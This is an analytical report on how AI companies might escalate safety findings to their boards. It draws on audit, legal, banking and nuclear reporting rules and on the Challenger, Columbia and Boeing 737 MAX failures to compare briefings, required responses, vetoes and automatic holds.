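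According to GAO, the accounting profession attributed the low count to boards usually acting once an auditor tells them about an illegal act. This is plausible, because a director who knows that the next letter will go to the SEC has a strong reason to settle the matter first. If this were the only reason, the low count would be a sign of success.

But by May 2003 the SEC had also brought seven actions against auditors for failing to make reports it believed they owed, about one for every four reports it had received. In five of the six settled cases, auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. These are only the failures the SEC found. The reports are confidential, so outside researchers cannot easily check how many problems boards fixed under pressure or how many problems auditors overlooked.

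### Complaints to the audit committee

Sarbanes-Oxley also gave employees a route to directors by requiring the audit committee of every listed company to have procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit their concerns confidentially and anonymously. A stock exchange cannot list a company that lacks these procedures, although the company first gets a chance to put them in place.

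The statute sets no deadline for reading a complaint, doesn't require the committee to answer it, and lets the committee decide how complaints reach its members. California's SB 53 is stricter here because it sets a quarterly timetable for sharing reports with directors. The committee's channel also covers a narrow range of subjects. A tester could use it to report that a company had hidden a liability, but not that its model helps people build weapons.

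To follow up a complaint, the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them. AI safety committees could benefit from the same power, because directors who have to ask management for an investigation budget reveal what they are investigating.

### Lawyers who go up the ladder

Congress suspected that company lawyers had helped conceal the frauds of that period, or at least ignored them, so it told the SEC to make lawyers report wrongdoing upwards inside the company. The resulting rule (SEC, 2012 edition) applies to lawyers who advise public companies on securities matters.

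1. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation must report it "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it. If there is no violation, the officer tells the lawyer why. Otherwise the officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and must tell the lawyer about them.
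3. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer takes the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. The lawyer may go there directly if reporting to the executives would be futile.
4. If the directors don't respond appropriately either, the lawyer must explain to them and the executives why the response falls short.

After that the duty ends, though the lawyer may still tell the SEC, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial injury.

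Several details make the rule easier to satisfy than this sequence suggests. A lawyer has to report only if a prudent and competent lawyer would have to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely, so there is no duty where competent lawyers could disagree. A junior lawyer can comply by telling a supervisor, who then takes over the duty. The company can also end the process if, with the directors' consent, it has another lawyer review the evidence and that lawyer advises that it has a "colorable" (at least arguable) defence.

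An AI company could weaken its own rule in the same way. Suppose an assessor thinks a safeguard has failed, but under the rule the matter is closed once a second expert finds the safeguard arguably adequate. Management could nearly always find such an expert. Directors should see the second opinion, but it shouldn't close the matter.

A company may instead set up a "qualified legal compliance committee" of at least three independent directors. A lawyer who reports a concern to it has no further duty to judge the company's response. The committee decides whether to investigate, recommends what the company should do, and may notify the SEC if the company doesn't comply. This spares the lawyer a difficult judgment, but the person most likely to notice if the committee drops the matter no longer has to check.

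The SEC originally wanted to go further. Its *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) describes a plan for "noisy withdrawal" for serious violations that were continuing or about to happen. An outside lawyer who received no appropriate response would have had to stop representing the company, tell the SEC within one business day of leaving, and disown any document he had helped prepare and now believed might be misleading. An in-house lawyer could have kept the job, but would also have had to disown such documents to the SEC.

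More commenters opposed this than supported it. Some said that Congress had not authorised it, or that it conflicted with state ethics rules. Foreign lawyers said it would make them break the law at home. The most interesting objection was that companies would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might learn something reportable. Supporters answered that without outside notice, the rule had no remedy for a company that refused to act. The SEC then proposed a milder version, in which the company rather than the lawyer would have reported the withdrawal, but it never adopted either version.

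The objection about meetings also applies to embedded assessors. Managers may tell assessors less if anything they say could reach a regulator. A company can reduce this risk by giving assessors direct access to test logs and internal systems, so they depend less on what managers choose to tell them.

The rule that survived has had little visible effect. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance* (2022) that the agency had not brought a single case for violating it in almost twenty years. She compared an unenforced rule to no rule at all. She also described cases in which lawyers gave executives the answer they wanted about what to disclose, and that advice then shielded the executives from charges. Some lawyers have surely reported problems up the ladder without outsiders hearing of it, but directors would be unwise to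 assume that lawyers will bring them every serious problem.

### Risk officers with two superiors

The rules for banks cover dangers that may be legal, so they are closer to the problem an AI company faces. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with $100 billion or more in assets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets the same reporting lines for some smaller holding companies.

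Each of these companies must have a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. The officer must tell the committee about emerging risks and about weaknesses in how the company manages risk. The committee must handle only risk oversight. It receives reports and meets at least every quarter, and keeps full records of its decisions. Its chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

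The double reporting line means that a chief executive who dislikes a finding cannot legitimately keep it from the committee. The company must also pay the officer in a way that is consistent with an objective view of its risks. But the rule does not require the committee to approve the officer's dismissal, and it sets no deadline for an urgent warning. If the officer reports that the bank is taking too much risk and the committee does nothing, the bank can carry on, so the rule amounts to a compulsory briefing in the terms used for AI releases.

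There is some evidence that risk officers' standing matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built a Risk Management Index for American bank holding companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. The index combines measures taken from companies' own filings, such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the risk committee was. An early version of the paper (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) covered the 74 largest listed bank holding companies.

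Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

The evidence that strong risk officers caused these results is weaker. A cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the results could reflect the chief executive's caution instead. Banks may also strengthen their controls because they plan to take more risk, which would hide part of the controls' benefit. In the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli still found the association after comparing each bank with itself over time, accounting for size, profitability and the chief executive's incentives,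 and applying a statistical correction for risk and controls influencing each other. These steps remove fixed differences between banks but cannot fully rule out a change of strategy that altered both the controls and the lending.

The index also measures the rank of the person giving the warning, but not how directors responded. The study is reasonable support for giving a head of safety a senior executive position and good pay. It provides much less evidence about whether an automatic hold would work better than a briefing.

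Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, so the rule for the larger companies applied to its parent. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In May 2022 Federal Reserve supervisors told the directors that their oversight was ineffective and the bank's risk management inadequate. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers. It also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

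Silicon Valley Bank's own model had shown that higher interest rates would push it past one of its risk limits. Management changed the model's assumptions, which removed the reported breach, but the bank still held the bonds. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the directors had failed to hold management to account, that managers had not given the full board adequate information, and that supervisors had not pressed hard enough for fixes. The directors lacked some information, but they knew they were overseeing the bank badly and left the main danger in place.

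A safety committee can guard against changes in assumptions fairly easily. If anyone revises the method behind a threshold after a model has crossed it, the committee should see the result under both the old and new methods.

### A personal duty at nuclear companies

US nuclear law places a duty on certain individuals as well as on companies. Under a 1974 statute, any director or responsible officer of a nuclear company who learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. The detailed rule is 10 CFR Part 21, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*. The description below follows its text as of June 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

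1. Someone documents a departure from technical requirements, such as a valve made from the wrong steel. The company has 60 days to decide whether it could create a substantial safety hazard.
2. If the company cannot decide in time, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the problem and saying when it will finish.
3. Once the evaluation confirms a defect, the company has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer.
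4. That person must notify the NRC within two days by fax or telephone, and in writing within 30 days.

A supplier that lacks the expertise to evaluate a problem has five working days to tell its customers, who must then evaluate it themselves. A director may delegate sending the notice but remains responsible for it. Directors and officers who "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify the NRC can face a personal civil penalty. This obligation is simpler than the oversight duty in Delaware because shareholders do not have to show years of neglect and no accident has to happen first.

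The interim report is the most useful part of the rule because it requires delays to be reported. Under many other escalation rules, a manager can delay a finding by studying it further. An AI company could give its testers five days to decide whether a result meets a trigger, and require a note to the safety committee on the fifth day if they haven't decided.

The rule allows a company almost ten weeks between documenting a defect and telephoning the NRC. That suits a pump that will run for forty years, but it is too slow for a model that ships in ten days. The rule also allows the company to inform a "responsible officer", such as a vice president, so the board may never hear about the defect.

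Operators of working power plants can usually satisfy Part 21 by filing the event reports that other NRC rules require. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but some operators took it to mean that they did not have to report a defect until it had caused an event. The NRC's inspector general criticised the resulting gaps in reporting in a 2011 audit.

These rules may change. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to overhaul its regulations, with a deadline of November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) lists Part 21 among the regulations that a proposal on very small reactors would affect. According to the eCFR, the newer rules for building advanced reactors keep the 60-day and five-day limits and add a trigger for a significant breakdown in the quality assurance programme.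 The equivalent of that trigger at an AI developer is to count a missing test as a finding.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident while all the older nuclear rules were in force. Cooling water containing boric acid leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, and over several years the acid ate through about six inches of steel. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, it was roughly the size of a football, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the highly pressurized water.

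During refuelling in 2000, staff found rust-coloured deposits on the lid and restarted the reactor without removing all of them. Rust also kept clogging the radiation monitors' filters, so workers changed them more often. Staff recorded each observation as a maintenance problem. Nobody combined the observations into a finding that the reactor vessel might be failing. Such a finding would have obliged an executive to act.

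The regulator also had a chance to intervene. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked nozzles at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their inspections and wanted the most vulnerable plants to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner, preferred to wait for its next planned shutdown, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31 but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

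The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision, and that staff had in effect demanded proof of danger before ordering a shutdown. The agency's chairman disputed the criticism. The plant kept running while the NRC and FirstEnergy negotiated, because running was the default. If the licence had required the reactor to stop on December 31 unless the owner had inspected the nozzles, FirstEnergy, rather than the NRC, would have had to produce the evidence.

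FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. It paid the agency a $5.45 million fine and, in 2006, agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted an engineer and an engineering manager, neither of them a director, of concealing information. A personal duty that begins when a director learns of a defect has little effect if employees several levels below don't pass the news up.

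### Too few reports and too many

Section 10A and the lawyers' rule both produce very little visible reporting, for similar reasons. An auditor or lawyer must first judge that the client or employer responded inadequately, then accuse it of breaking the law, and may lose the business or the job for doing so. Most of the harm from staying silent falls on other people.

Rules can also produce far too many reports. American banks must tell the Treasury about transactions that look suspicious. They face large penalties for failing to report one but almost none for filing an unnecessary report, and the customer never finds out. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Bankers call much of this defensive filing. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of this "crying wolf" problem, banks report everything if the fines for not reporting rise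 far enough, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

This affects how an AI company should penalise people who break its escalation rule. If a tester can lose her bonus for failing to report a borderline result, she will send the committee every borderline result. The company would do better to punish deliberate concealment severely, treat honest misjudgments as a reason to clarify the trigger, and rely on the auditor's sampling to find results that nobody reported.

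It is harder to establish whether the rules prevent disasters than how often people use them. The bank study offers the only statistical evidence here, and it concerns the rank of risk officers. For auditors, lawyers and nuclear suppliers, when a board quietly fixes a problem, the fix leaves little trace, while a failure leads to an inquiry. Failures like Davis-Besse therefore show where a rule can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often it works.

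### What a company can copy without a regulator

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | An auditor concludes that the company has not dealt with a material illegal act | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | The board, then the SEC | The auditor reports to the SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | An employee complains about accounting or auditing | None | The audit committee, through its own procedures | Nothing |
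| Lawyers' rule | A lawyer sees credible evidence of a material violation | At once, then a "reasonable time" for a response | The chief legal officer, then independent directors | The lawyer must object to the directors and may tell the SEC |
| Noisy withdrawal (never adopted) | Directors fail to deal with a serious, continuing violation | One business day | The SEC | The rule set no further step |
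| Bank risk committees | The chief risk officer sees an emerging risk or a weakness in controls | Reports at least quarterly | The risk committee and the chief executive | The bank carries on |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | A defect could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate, five working days to inform, two days to notify | A director or responsible officer, then the NRC | The director or officer may face a personal penalty |

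An AI company can adopt many of these features on its own. Its board can give the head of safety a second reporting line, appoint outside assessors and set their pay itself, set a deadline for evaluating results, and require an interim note when the deadline passes. It can also hold a launch until the committee answers, which none of the six rules requires.

Other features depend on somebody outside the company. The threat in Section 10A works because the SEC can investigate and has staff who can understand what an auditor sends it. A company also can't credibly promise to punish its own board. Only the law can fine a director personally, suspend a professional who stays silent, or protect an assessor from lawsuits by third parties.

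Safety warnings about AI can go to some outside bodies, such as the European AI Office and California's Attorney General, but no American federal agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

A contract could fill part of the gap. Suppose an outside assessor tells the safety committee that a biological-weapons safeguard has failed, and the committee has five days to reply. If it doesn't reply in writing, the contract could let the assessor send the finding to a named authority on the sixth day and announce that it has done so, without the technical details that would help an attacker. As under Section 10A, the directors could avoid this by dealing with the problem in time. But the authority might have no power to stop the launch, so the company would still need its own hold on the launch in the meantime.

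## Warnings that did not bind: Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Official inquiries and a Delaware court traced what employees knew before these accidents and how much of it reached the people in charge. We can use their accounts to roughly check what a binding escalation rule could have prevented.

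### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA classed the seals as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the work. In July 1985, after finding damage to a secondary ring, Marshall placed a formal constraint on later launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the senior officials responsible for Challenger's final launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

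The warning about cold weather began the day before the launch:

1. In the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and the leak of hot gas past them had been the worst so far.
2. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol told managers at Marshall. One of them, Judson Lovingood, suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.
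3. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.
4. At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes alone and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then agreed to recommend launching.
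5. At 11 p.m. Thiokol announced its new position. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up.
6. About half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea. They did not mention the seals.
7. At 5 a.m. Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the two sides had settled it. Lucas had no formal part in the launch decision and passed nothing on.

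Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Thiokol's recommendation had roughly the force of a veto while it stood, because Hardy would not overrule it. But the company's executives, not its engineers, held that veto. The Rogers Commission concluded that the executives reversed the recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him.

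Mulloy did not think he had hidden anything. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints, so he saw no need for a waiver, and he considered the matter a booster problem that people at his own level had resolved. Aldrich described a similar gap in the written reports. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich never received reports of it through the anomaly reporting system.

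NASA could have had a mandatory escalation rule that sent any contractor's recommendation against launching to the launch director within an hour, even if the contractor later withdrew it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, would then have heard about the seals that evening, and he testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. If the rule had also put an automatic hold on the countdown, someone outside Thiokol and Marshall would have had to approve restarting it, even after Thiokol changed its mind.

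A hold would also have shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted to launch. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to show "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, when contractors normally had to show that it was safe. They couldn't, because their data were thin and a flight launched at 75°F had leaked too. Mulloy pointed to 24 successful flights under the existing rules, but these were weak evidence of safety, like the tester's forty clean refusals in the earlier example. A shuttle that failed on average once in 25 launches would still have about a 38% chance of surviving 24 in a row, and none of those launches had been as cold. An escalation rule would not have given the engineers better data, but a hold would have made the lack of data a reason to wait.

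### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank. It struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes how engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next morning. The film did not show whether the foam had damaged the wing.

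Within six days, engineers and a contractor made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken. One came from the head of the group that reviewed the film, another from Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, and the third from a manager at a contractor. The Defense Department heard and began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the managers running the mission, then asked colleagues who needed the pictures. None of them claimed the request, and NASA cancelled it.

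Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. On January 24, Ham's group heard a summary of Rocha's team's analysis. The summary described the foam as no danger to the flight and left out most of the team's uncertainty. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

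Furniss reported for FlightGlobal that Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia investigation, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a defence agency's offer of images, but that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome. The investigators later judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, with difficulty, if NASA had found the damage early.

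The requests had no force because nobody was required to answer them. The engineers were also in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers had been. Managers wanted evidence of a serious problem before they would order pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence.

An automatic hold is of little use once a shuttle is in orbit, so a required response would have suited this case better. For example, NASA could have had a rule that a safety team's request for data goes ahead unless a named manager speaks to the team and refuses in writing. Ham would then have had to find out who wanted the pictures and why. She might still have refused, because she doubted that foam could do serious harm and thought NASA could do little about damage during the flight.

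### The technical authority that NASA built

Mulloy could waive a safety constraint on a booster whose schedule he also managed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority to end arrangements of that kind. The authority would set technical requirements, approve any waiver and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

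NASA set up such an authority in 2005 under its chief engineer and reorganised it the following year. Engineering, safety and medical specialists now work alongside each project but answer to their own chiefs, and the project needs their agreement before it accepts a remaining safety risk. Someone who disagrees with an important decision can also use a formal dissent process:

1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
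2. They present this to the managers and technical authorities one level up, who decide.
3. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the dispute can rise further, as far as the head of NASA.

This combines mandatory escalation with a required response, but it does not automatically put the decision on hold. NASA's rules state a preference for settling a dispute before anyone acts on the decision, but they allow a project manager to proceed "at risk" in the meantime if the next level up knows.

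The new arrangement faced a test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the launch because engineers had not yet redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard their objections but overruled them. He explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely. The reform left Griffin free to launch, but he knew who objected and why. Nobody at his level had known that before the Challenger launch in 1986.

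Later reviews were less encouraging. In 2005, seven members of the group that assessed the return to flight wrote that NASA's leaders often failed to set the right tone or hold people accountable. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office found that some officials with technical authority who worked on NASA's new rocket and crew capsule also had programme jobs that involved cost and schedule. It warned that their interests could conflict.

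Reforms can also fade. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's safety culture struggling to preserve what remained of an older and stronger programme. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation after the changes that followed Challenger.

### When a warning becomes routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the important decisions came years before the teleconference and that engineers had shared in them. She was disputing the familiar account, in which engineers knew the truth and managers silenced them. When O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, concluded that it was within a safe margin and flew again. Each flight made similar damage easier to accept on the next, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

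Boisjoly's own testimony partly supports Vaughan. He told the inquiry that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. On Vaughan's account, the managers at the teleconference were applying NASA's usual demand for firm data to an argument that rested on weak data, rather than knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule.

The Rogers Commission also described a gradual process, in which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But it put more blame on managers. It found that NASA had played down the joint's problems in briefings, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. Both accounts can be partly right, because someone who believes a problem is minor will also leave it out of a briefing.

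Columbia fits Vaughan's account closely. Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers assigned someone to look into the strike but did not class it as an anomaly, and they kept launching shuttles.

An escalation rule has little effect if the people applying it no longer see anything unusual. A trigger should therefore compare each result with a fixed standard, not only with the previous result. The designers of the booster joint did not intend the rings to erode at all, so a rule based on the original design would have covered every case of damage.

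The earlier sample clause on biological-weapons safeguards is partly vulnerable to this problem. It requires a notice when an automated test shows a higher failure rate than the committee last saw. Over ten notices, a committee could watch the rate rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100 and accept each small increase. The committee should also set a maximum rate before testing begins and review the total change since then at each notice.

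### Boeing's board before and after the crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in flight. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down but relied on a single sensor prone to false readings. Boeing's analysis found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but the company assumed that pilots would respond within four.

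Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, set out shareholders' allegations about the directors. In the summer of 2018, an engineer at the 737 factory told the programme's general manager that his "internal warning bells" were going off. Similar complaints reached some senior executives, but none reached the board. Boeing's main internal body for safety concerns had no way of reporting to directors.

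On October 29, 2018, MCAS forced a Lion Air flight into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated that without a software fix the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing agreed in its own assessment. But when chief executive Dennis Muilenburg first wrote to the directors, a week after the crash, he said the aircraft was safe and did not mention MCAS. The board spent five minutes of its December meeting on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February it decided to put off an investigation at least until regulators had finished theirs. Thirteen days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

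Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed under both prongs of the oversight duty. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and no protocol required managers to report on it. Muilenburg chose when to send the directors safety information, and most of it was favourable. Five days after the second crash, a director sent an email proposing that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. This was one of the more sensible things a director did, but Zurn took it as evidence that the directors knew they should have had a system for overseeing safety.

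In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the ruling rested on a partial record. The parties settled in November 2021, before a trial could test the facts, and insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The settlement requires Boeing to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to have different people serve as chair and chief executive. It also covers safety reports to the board and an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which the board had created in August 2019.

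The reforms faced a severe test on January 5, 2024, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The table compares the board's position with what shareholders alleged about 2018.

| | Lion Air crash, 2018 | Door plug failure, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
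| Aircraft safety on the board's agenda | Not regularly | At every meeting |
| Deadline for telling directors about a serious incident | None | 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
| First meeting after the incident | An optional call after 25 days, without minutes | A committee meeting within a day |
| Shareholders' oversight claim against directors | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed |

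Directors learned about the door plug much faster, but the reforms did not prevent the failure. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets. Nobody put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the plug afterwards, so there was no finding to escalate.

The directors did know about broader problems. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes reports to the board about inexperienced workers, a supplier's defects, and employees who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. The 2023 compliance report acknowledged that efforts to fix the certification problem had not yet meaningfully improved it. Each warning came with management's plan for dealing with it, which made it easy for directors to let the work continue.

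Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She held that many of the reports concerned ordinary business risks, that some had no connection to the missing bolts, and that managers were already working on the problems. She also worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into "evidence of disloyalty".

The ruling means that the shareholders had not shown bad faith, but it does not establish that the reforms worked. An FAA audit after the accident identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements. The agency also limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and refused to lift the cap until Boeing satisfied the agency. The cap works much like an automatic hold, though it came from outside the company and after the failure.

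A binding rule would probably have mattered most in the months between the two crashes. If managers had been required to send the board any official estimate of crash risk within 24 hours, directors would have had the FAA's figure about four months before the second crash. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. But the FAA had the figure and let the aircraft keep flying, so the directors might have done the same. An automatic hold would have kept the fleet on the ground until they decided otherwise. It would also have grounded fleets after crashes caused by weather or pilot error, unless the rule covered only suspected design faults.

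For the door plug, lack of progress would have been a more useful trigger. Boeing could have required the committee to make a written decision about the pace of production whenever management reported the same serious risk two years running without improvement. The directors might have kept the same pace, but they would have had to make that decision instead of reading another plan. An AI company's safety committee could apply the same rule to a safeguard that testers keep rating as weak.

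### The problem of hindsight

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards, so the warnings they find are mostly ones that proved right. A launch that engineers opposed but that went well does not get a presidential commission. The officials who testify also know the outcome. Thomas may well have been sincere in saying that he would have stopped the Challenger launch, but he said it after seven people had died.

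Suppose an agency receives 200 objections to launches over twenty years, and one of them comes before a disaster. The inquiry will study that one and ask how anyone could have ignored it, but the manager who ignored it had seen many similar objections followed by safe flights. A rule that stopped the launch after every objection would have prevented the disaster and caused up to 199 other delays. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the harm from delays as well as the harm from a disaster, and an inquiry normally measures only the harm from the disaster.

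A safe outcome does not prove that a warning was wrong. If the chief engineer and head of safety believed in 2006 that the shuttle had a one-in-fifty chance of serious damage, they could have been right and the shuttle would still probably have returned safely. A decision to heed a warning can be just as hard to judge. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its crew because of doubts about its thrusters. The capsule landed safely, but that doesn't show that NASA should have put the crew aboard.

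A safety committee can reduce this problem by recording every formal objection, including those it overrules, along with the author's estimate of the risk and what happened afterwards. If testers gave each of twenty launches a one-in-ten chance of a serious incident, about two should have had one if the estimates were accurate. A company with few launches would need years to learn much from the record, and for catastrophic risks it might never have enough cases. For ordinary safeguard failures, the record would help directors judge which warnings to trust.

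## Choosing between a briefing, a required response, a veto and an automatic hold

Once a company has decided which safety findings must reach its board, it has to decide what happens when they arrive. A stronger rule makes a real danger harder to ignore. But it also makes false alarms more disruptive and may discourage people from reporting at all, so the strongest rule isn't always the best one.

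### How each degree works and how it fails

A briefing is fast because it requires no vote. The chief executive can telephone the committee's chair in the morning and have engineers repairing the safeguard by the afternoon. Testers can also be more candid, because they can mention an odd result they do not yet understand without stopping anyone's work. A briefing also leaves the decision with the people who know the model best.

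A briefing is weak because directors can listen and move on to other business, as Boeing's did after the first crash. A committee can check for this by counting how many of the past year's briefings changed a plan. If none of forty did, either management was right every time or nobody was really questioning it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, likewise think that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better sign of control than the number of stops.

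A required response makes directors commit to a position, and a director who must sign a reason for launching will usually look for a good one. The response may add little work, since some rules already require part of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that European guidance requires companies' reports on a model to include their reasons for deploying it.

Coroners in the Australian state of Victoria have used required responses for years. An organisation that receives a coroner's safety recommendation must reply in writing within three months, and the court publishes the reply, but the organisation may reject the recommendation. *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 90 organisations about 164 recommendations. The organisations had adopted 37% and rejected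 27%, and had already taken the recommended action in the other 36% of cases. For about half of the recommendations they adopted, they said the compulsory, public reply was an important reason. But a 2008 study, done before replies were compulsory, found that organisations in Victoria had accepted 39% of coroners' recommendations at least in part. The duty to reply may therefore have produced better explanations without changing many decisions.

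England and Wales have a similar rule, with a 56-day deadline for replies to coroners' reports, according to *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*. Many recipients miss the deadline. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* found replies from National Health Service bodies to only 60 of 118 reports. Baker and colleagues (2023) read 210 replies about deaths linked to mental health and, according to *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, found that organisations gave generic answers, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, or blamed somebody else. A safety committee has the same problem if it keeps replying late or pastes the same paragraph into each reply.

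A veto is the most flexible of the four. Directors can postpone a launch by three days, limit it to a few customers, or leave it alone, and the power imposes no burden when they don't use it. But using it means confronting the chief executive, often at short notice and with less information than he has. If directors hesitate, the launch proceeds. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator. It expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

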